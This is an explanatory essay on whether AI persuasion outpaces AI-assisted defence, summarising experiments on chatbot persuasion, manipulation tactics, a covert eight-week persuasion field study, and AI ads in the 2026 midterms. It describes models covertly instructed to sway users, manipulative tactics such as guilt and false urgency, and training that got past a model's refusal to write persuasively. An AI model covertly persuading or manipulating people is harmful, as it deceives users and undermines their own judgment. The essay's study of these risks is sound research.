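# AI persuasion against AI-assisted defence when everyone has capable models

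## What would it mean for persuasion and defence to be balanced?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Examples include a chatbot that talks a voter out of a position and a program that drafts thousands of versions of a campaign message. The same language models can help the people being targeted by checking claims, finding the other side of a dispute or flagging messages that look like scams. If every government, campaign and citizen can run a capable model, both uses will be common, and people who study the subject disagree about which will prevail. Some expect personal AI defenders to cancel most of what AI persuaders gain. Others expect persuaders to keep an advantage, which raises the question of whether one state could dominate another by persuading its population instead of fighting it.

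### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion can be honest or dishonest. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from coercion, which uses threats and other irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. People can, at least in theory, resist persuasion.

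They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as when a doctor shows a smoker the mortality figures. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A shop does this when it displays a fake countdown clock. Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. A companion app can make a lonely user feel guilty for logging off without saying anything untrue.

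El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds the selective use of facts, where there may be no clear line at all. This complicates defence, because a filter that catches only false statements will miss both the shaming and the selective use of facts, while one that removes everything one-sided will remove most political speech.

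Counter-persuasion is any attempt to prevent, answer or undo someone else's persuasion. It includes a friend's rebuttal, a warning label on a forged video, and an AI assistant that finds the figures an advertisement left out. Counter-persuasion is often itself persuasion, and is not necessarily honest. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, imagines technology companies optimising automated corrections to change minds as effectively as possible, with experts and authorities supplying the approved beliefs. In that scenario, the corrections are very close to propaganda.

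Subversion is covert or deniable action by one state inside another, meant to weaken the target or change its policy without open war. It need not involve persuasion, since secretly paying a minister would count. When it does, it usually relies on an influence operation, an organised campaign to shift opinion or behaviour, often under false identities. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran one during the 2016 American election. Barnes reports that it spent $1.25 million a month, considers that a very small sum, and thinks it unclear how much effect the money had.

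### The offense-defense balance

The idea of a balance between attack and defence comes from the study of war, where the political scientist Robert Jervis set it out in 1978. Offence has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own, and defence has it when protecting is easier. A more exact measure is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it is less than a dollar, two states of similar size can both be safe at the same time, and an arms race between them tends to settle down. If it is more, both do better by building forces for attack, and waiting for the other to move becomes dangerous. Jervis also thought it crucial whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

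Measured by cost, persuasion and defence are balanced when changing a mind costs about as much as preventing or undoing the change. Offensive and defensive tools look much harder to tell apart in persuasion than they were with armies. A fortress cannot invade anyone, but a model that writes good rebuttals can also write good propaganda if instructed to, so a government that builds a large system for counter-persuasion gives its neighbours some reason to worry.

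Balance can be measured in money or in other ways. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviews how writers on computer security have used the term "offense-defense balance" and finds that they have used it to mean the likelihood of conflict, spending, damage, the power to coerce, and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it is more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance.

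The inconvenience of defending against persuasion deserves more weight than it usually gets. In Barnes's pessimistic forecast, the main defence left against fake personas is for people to trust nobody they have not met in real life. This would stop persuaders, but it would also prevent strangers with good arguments from convincing anyone, a harm that budgets do not include.

### Why equal models need not give equal results

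Attackers and defenders have symmetric access when they can run equally capable models. One way to achieve this is through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. The two sides may still have unequal data, computing power or audiences. Persuasion and defence may also be unbalanced because the two sides use their models for different tasks.

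Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting against every one. They give the example of deepfakes, which people can make with fairly accessible tools. Defenders have to detect subtle anomalies, keep up with adversaries who adapt, and fit protections into many separate platforms.

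Persuaders also get simpler feedback than defenders, because they can measure success by asking people whether they changed their minds. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations to train an AI on, with people earning $20 an hour to talk to it. Defenders can't simply count changed minds as failures, because some of the people who changed their minds were right to do so.

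Timing also tends to help the attacker, who picks the moment and the target. If a forged recording appears two days before a vote, fact-checkers have only two days to respond. But Lohn lists nine proposed advantages for each side in cyber conflict, and several of the defenders' advantages seem to apply to persuasion too. Attacks take time, defenders outnumber attackers, and defenders shape the environment in which attackers operate. For example, a platform that limits how fast new accounts can post slows every later campaign that relies on them.

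The comparison with computer security doesn't hold for the audience, because nobody controls the public the way a company controls its own network, where it can close a port. People may enjoy a misleading message, pass it on, ignore the warning attached to it, or switch off an assistant that interrupts too often. They are equally free to ignore the attacker's messages.

### Five steps from message to action

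A persuader must complete five steps to change a population's behaviour, and a defender can intervene at any of them.

1. **Getting to people.** The message needs a channel, such as a social media feed, a phone call or a chatbot that people already use. Platforms can remove fake accounts, and a personal filter can screen what comes in.

2. **Holding their attention.** Barnes thinks the shortage of personalised interaction time is what mainly limits persuasion today. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can supply a friend for every voter. An AI companion could. Defenders can compete for the same hours or try to limit the time people spend with such systems. These first two steps together determine reach, the share of a population that a message gets to and that attends to it.

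3. **Shifting their view.** Here the persuader relies on the quality of the message and on targeting, which means choosing or tailoring it by using what is known about the recipient. The defender can answer with counter-arguments or with a warden, a second AI that watches a conversation and privately warns the user when it sees signs of manipulation. The defender also benefits from any truth advantage, the extent to which true claims are easier to make convincing than false ones, given equal skill and effort.

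4. **Making the shift last.** A persuader does not have to convince anyone permanently in one sitting. As Barnes points out, it is enough to become the source a person trusts most, so long as the person comes back before the effect wears off. A later correction can work for the defender, and so can a habit of consulting several sources.

5. **Turning it into action.** Some stated beliefs guide what people do, while others serve mostly as a badge of membership in a group. Barnes suspects that the badges are easier to change and matter less. A defender can still act after the persuasion has succeeded: a bank that delays a large transfer by a day may stop a scam whose victim is fully convinced.

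The shift in view is the easiest step to measure, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after a message. They report the change in percentage points or standard deviations. A party that rises from 48% to 50% of the vote gains two percentage points, although its share has grown by about 4%. Researchers also use points to report movement on an opinion scale from 0 to 100. Barnes cites a review of propaganda and misinformation studies in which the measurable effects were small, around one or two points of vote share, but most of the exposures were also small, such as minutes of television a week.

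A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and it lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Suppose support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, has a standard deviation of 25. A message that raises the average by 5 then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a rise of 0.3 would be the same size. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

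A message affects an election much less than it affects opinion, because only a fraction of people go on from each step to the next, and those fractions multiply. In an invented example, a message gets to 40% of voters and a quarter of those attend to it, which is 10% of all voters. It changes the minds of 8% of that group. Half of the people persuaded still hold the new view on polling day, and three quarters of those vote on it. The result is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.003, or three voters in a thousand. If they all switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two moves by 0.6 percentage points, which is enough to decide only a very close race. A defender who halves any one of these factors halves the result, and so can work on whichever step is easiest to disrupt. An experiment that ensures people receive the message and attend to it leaves out the first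 two factors.

### The opening positions

The optimistic case starts from the idea that everyone could have an AI on their own side. In a talk covered by Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), Alex Pentland, a data scientist at the MIT Media Lab, proposed "loyal agents" that help people reflect on their choices without handing them answers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, the page for a joint project with Consumer Reports, warns that companies can optimise agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives instead of the people the agents represent. The project deals mainly with buying and other transactions, so applying it to political persuasion is an extrapolation. Most customers also do not yet get this loyalty. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, observes that commercial AI providers generally do not contract as fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to put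 the client's interests first.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues more broadly in *d/acc* (2025) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, provided they do not hand more power to a central authority. The worry is that a central authority is often itself the source of the risk. Information is one of the fields Buterin has in mind, alongside biological, physical and computer security. One of Buterin's favourite examples is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts.

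Buterin applied this to persuasion in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. Buterin recommends a less monolithic information ecosystem and AI that runs on a person's own device and is explicitly loyal to that person. The defender's AI need not match the attacker's, because a superintelligent persuader facing a human plus "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" is a much fairer contest than the persuader against the human alone. Buterin admits that universal adoption would be very difficult on a short timeline, and suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and other direct decision-makers might be enough. That fallback suits a crisis that a few officials settle, but it does much less for an election or a referendum,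 where voters decide.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would build the loyal analyzers, and when. In the scenario's worst ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading AI is free to undermine those who try. Much of this objection depends on one developer being far ahead, so it is weaker under symmetric access. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raises a point in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that applies even without such a lead. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defences really do tend to stay ahead. A model could be capable of this without anyone having turned it into a product that people use. Tom Davidson, another participant, is more hopeful, arguing that developers who fear for their own lives have a reason to pay for defensive work.

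Kokotajlo was already pessimistic about persuasion in 2020, but less so than later. Kokotajlo then expected persuasion tools and defences to improve gradually together, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse but not ruined. The tools could learn quickly from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists had slow and noisy feedback. Kokotajlo allowed that the balance between ideologies might not change if they all had equal tools, but expected larger ideologies to have more money and data. Kokotajlo thought it possible but not probable that the truth would win out.

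Barnes's view is also mixed. People evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so an untrusted stranger should have few easy tricks for changing someone's important actions in a short exchange. Barnes put the chance at 15% that highly competent persuasion would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called the number very made-up. Barnes gave a 30% chance to a subtler route, in which a person comes to rely on an assistant that is competent in daily matters, trusts it on questions they cannot check, and lets it filter their news. That assistant is hard to tell apart from the loyal agent that the optimists want everyone to have, except in whose interests it serves.

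## How persuasive are today's models, and why?

Barnes and Kokotajlo were guessing what persuasive AI would be capable of. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people, and their findings changed between 2025 and 2026.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, found in a search up to May 2025, that compared a language model directly with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied a lot between studies, and some of the models were already old. In four of the seven studies, people read a single text instead of talking to the model, and three of those four used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared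 a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and found no consistent evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more.

### AI against expert humans

The strongest evidence that AI has since become more persuasive than humans comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

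In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation in which either a human stranger or a frontier model argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A typical conversation took six exchanges and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the effects below are shifts relative to that group.

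The team sought out good human persuaders. Besides 132 ordinary online workers, they recruited 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. For the third experiment, the team added 19 professional canvassers, who had each had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament recruits, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

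| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Across the first two experiments, even the highest estimate for an individual human persuader was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

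In the fourth experiment, participants received an unexpected £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. This shows that the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than changing a vote.

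Most of the effect on opinion faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

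The setting also favoured persuasion. The participants were paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, doubts that the AIs' lead over professionals carries over outside the lab. Linch also counts grabbing attention and building relationships as persuasion, and experiments of this kind measure neither. Some field evidence supports this doubt. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), weeks of covert persuasion would shift a vote by an estimated 1 point, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation.

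### Speed and volume

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tried to close the gap from both ends. They invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their effect on opinion rose by one point, which could easily be chance, to 9.7. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's figure of 4.6 for uncoached debaters compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

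The team also made the AI reply more slowly and briefly. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds over each reply and written about 54 words, while the AI had begun replying in under a second and written 294 words. In the restricted version, the AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

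The slowed AI had the same knowledge as before, and its conversations had almost exactly as many exchanges, but it could no longer present a lot of text quickly. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants rated the slowed version's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by roughly half as much, and they found the slowed version more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. After controlling for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

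This is good evidence that the AI's lead comes from speed and length, but weaker evidence that it comes from the facts themselves. The experiment changed speed and length together, and a long instant reply may also leave the reader less time to think of an objection. The claim counts don't fully match the results either. Judging from the coaching figures, debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five after it, so the slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the people it tied with. The rules also slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. A campaign worker with a folder of ready replies would be faster.

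Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cannot tell which of these explanations is right. The third would come close to manipulation, because the listener would be reacting to the length of the list rather than its content.

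### Size, training and prompts

An earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already linked persuasion to the amount of information a model gives. To find out what makes one model more persuasive than another, the researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

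Persuasiveness rises slowly with model size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be much larger.

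The researchers then trained models to persuade in two ways. First, they trained a model further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which produced no detectable gain. The second method used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models, but only about 0.6 for commercial models whose developers had already trained them extensively.

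Prompting was the easiest way to make models more persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences. The researchers estimated that combining the best of everything they had tried would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed.

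Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Over the whole project, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the instruction to supply facts and 78% with other instructions. Its accuracy was also about 13 points lower than the older version's, and the reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 2 points. The errors look like a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. With the instruction to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, against fewer than 10 otherwise, and it may have run short of accurate ones. Listeners offer little check on these errors, since in the 2026 experiments the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt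 that their partner had lied.

### Advertisements, elections and manipulation

Newer models have also been more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. A conversation with a model raised support for giving illegal immigrants lower in-state college fees by 20 points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models were more than twice as persuasive as an advertisement, but the advertisement's figure came from an earlier study because the video had failed to load. The chatbots had more time to persuade people, since they wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation and the advertisements lasted a minute at most.

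These experiments complicate the idea that giving people more information makes models more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instructions as the British team and found no overall gain. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok, but they cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers moved people no further than others, while those in which the model suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition, moved them most. The suggestion may not have caused the shift, because a model may suggest a petition only to someone who is already starting to agree. The two sets of findings are compatible, because the 2026 British study gave every AI the fact-heavy instructions in its policy experiments. Its results therefore can't show whether using the same speed and length in some other way would have worked better.

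Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. A brief conversation moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a report in Science News. This held even before the 2024 presidential election, when pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris bots did the reverse. Opinions of presidential candidates are presumably much harder to shift than opinions of college fees, so this may be the most surprising of these results. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and a real campaign would first have to get voters into the conversation.

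All of this concerns models that mostly argue. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies of whether manipulation makes models more persuasive, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided cards. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave another version the same goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive.

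In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies and the second in 9%. Both changed more minds than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of opinion and maligning outsiders with larger ones, but these correlations don't establish cause. Results differed by subject. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening existing views, and on supplements it was better at reversing them. Results also differed between India and the other two countries. King (2026) cautions in DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Still, if the policy result holds up, a defence that looks only for manipulative wording will miss much of what changes people's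 minds about politics.

### What changes when both sides have the models

A human opponent cannot write 294 words in under a second, but another AI can. If speed and length explain AI's lead over human debaters, that lead should disappear when both sides have AI, although people would still read no faster. None of these experiments tested this directly, because each participant heard from only one persuader and no opponent replied.

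Models with equal general capability are not necessarily equally persuasive. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by about 19 points and Grok 4 by about 12, and the two versions of GPT-4o differed although they were supposedly the same size. Two campaigns using leading models could therefore be several points apart because of a developer's training choices. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that a company supplying both sides could favour one by deciding which positions its models will argue for. This would increase the company's influence even if every user had the same access.

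Open-weight models would weaken that control, so it matters how well small ones can learn to persuade. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, using the reward model to choose replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the reward model was a specially trained GPT-4o, so the complete system still depended on a large commercial model.

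Two later projects removed that dependence, but their tests were less convincing. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the same Llama model that had most of its tendency to refuse requests removed. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, and then on a collection of persuasive arguments. Among 835 American participants, the model's texts had an effect 0.30 standard deviations larger after the second stage than after the first. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model argue poorly, so part of that gain could be recovery. A further stage that trained the model to prefer stronger arguments over weaker ones added nothing. The British team had found the opposite, with no gain from imitation and a clear gain from selecting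 the best replies, so it is not yet settled which training method works best.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model half that size without human participants. Their persuader practised on a simulated listener, another AI playing a person with a hidden reason to resist. After each exchange, the researchers measured how likely the listener was to answer yes to questions such as whether it felt more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for any increase. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, against 25.8% for the best of five off-the-shelf models, some of them much larger. It is unknown whether the trained model would persuade people. DeepMind's team found that Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated participants than with real ones, which suggests that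 the two kinds of conversation differ.

Persuasive ability will probably spread beyond the big developers, though with some delay. The models are already public, but records of which replies changed real people's minds are still scarce. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the 2026 team to share most of its transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive model. A campaign that already exchanges text messages with millions of voters could start collecting its own records.

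## Do attention, trust and targeting favour the persuader?

A persuader must first reach people and then hold their attention. Researchers do both by paying people to talk to a chatbot, but outside the laboratory persuaders have to do both themselves. It might help them that people already spend time with chatbots, that some trust the ones they use, and that a persuader with personal data can choose what to say and to whom.

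### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The best evidence on attention comes from a field experiment by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one, such as web search and voice, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 signed up, and 3,160 active users entered the experiment.

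For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to plan trips or check political claims with the chatbot, which had no political agenda, so that they would get used to it. They then randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026. One group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. In the final survey, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

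Eight weeks of stealth argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is at the edge of what the experiment could detect. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a specific proposal to pay every adult about $1,500 a month, the stealth argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the stealth argument runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it might have no effect on a real vote.

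The main obstacle was that the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it connects to jobs, money and automation, and they expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to hear about it. After five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home screen, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had heard about basic income at least once. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances to bring them up, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%. The researchers also cite Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude, which show that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations in the last week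 of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote about 0.01%.

But people who never heard the argument account for only part of the roughly tenfold gap. Among those who heard it because of the secret instruction, the estimated effect is 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The gap is therefore a factor of about two from people not hearing the argument, multiplied by a factor of about five from its weaker effect on those who did.

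One reason for the second factor is that when the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Another is that the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the day before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. This suggests that the effect fades quickly, although people who discuss money the day before a survey may also differ from others in other ways. The researchers also predicted from earlier conversations who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third heard the argument 2.4 times as often as the bottom third and their views moved no further, though even they heard it only about twice on average.

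The instruction itself seems to have been adequate, because the chatbot could shift opinion modestly once the subject came up. In an earlier test on the same platform, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and told it to take a positive view. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

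Participants in the stealth group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. They did not use it detectably less during the eight weeks. To get more than one point, a persuader would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and users would notice either sooner.

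The experiment covered one subject, which most Americans rarely think about, and the researchers would expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. But they probably understated what a determined persuader could do, because they kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. The researchers dropped a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the effect was so small, and nobody knows how long it lasted. An experiment with one chatbot also cannot show what happens when someone hears the same view from a chatbot, a news feed and a colleague in the same week.

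### What a persuaded voter costs

If people will not raise politics themselves, a campaign has to pay for their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations in which the person typed anything. With five cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68. In their experiment, a conversation still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later, so persuading one voter takes about 20 conversations and costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting on Prolific, a site where people answer surveys for money, lowered it to $48. Their estimate for a conventional video advertisement was $100 per voter persuaded.

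That comparison depends heavily on one assumption. The team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%. The team used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect, which they acknowledge may flatter the chatbot. With the same prices and other assumptions, the cost per persuaded voter changes enormously:

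| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% | $7 | $341–526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top row. A conversation probably loses less of its effect than an advertisement, because its cost already includes finding someone willing to talk. But a chatbot at $74 would become more expensive than the $100 advertisement if it lost about a quarter of its effect, and one at $48 would if it lost about half. Chen and colleagues also noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific.

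Getting enough people to talk to the chatbot is harder still. Of the 8,253 Meta users who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (fewer than 1%) typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would yield 57,000 votes at most, and that a month of YouTube advertisements shown to 42 million people would yield 21,000. The two methods yield almost the same number of votes per person shown the advertisement. The chatbots in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models would persuade more of the people who talk to them, but that would not make more people click on the advertisement.

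A persuader can also change minds without a conversation. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had people read a 200-word message from the same AI instead of talking to it, the effect was roughly two thirds as large. Someone who will never chat with a campaign may still read a paragraph from it, though people read more carefully in an experiment than when scrolling through a feed.

### The 2026 midterm elections

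American campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The spending was still under 3% of the total for campaign advertising, which *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) put at more than $7 billion. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their AI material. Many viewers took the advertisements for real, according to a poll covered in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026), but being fooled by a video does not necessarily change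 how someone votes.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the elections count against the idea that AI is powerfully persuasive. Republicans bought most of the AI advertisements and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, the polls should have partly missed a late swing towards Republicans, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reaches a similar conclusion. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

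This evidence rules out only a large effect. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and a one-point effect would be undetectable within a four-point error. The $187 million in spending was also a different test from the laboratory experiments, because the AI-generated material was still video, and AI mainly changed how much it cost to make.

Text messages come closer to the conversations that work in experiments. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Such systems can text with thousands of people daily and keep a record of the issues each one raises, and some of them also argue for the candidate. But few voters take part. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those were still engaged after an hour, or two to three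 of every thousand voters texted. In Wisconsin, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters, and Wisconsin Public Radio reported that just over 10,000 responded. If every response had led to a conversation as effective as those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the campaign would have gained about 500 votes.

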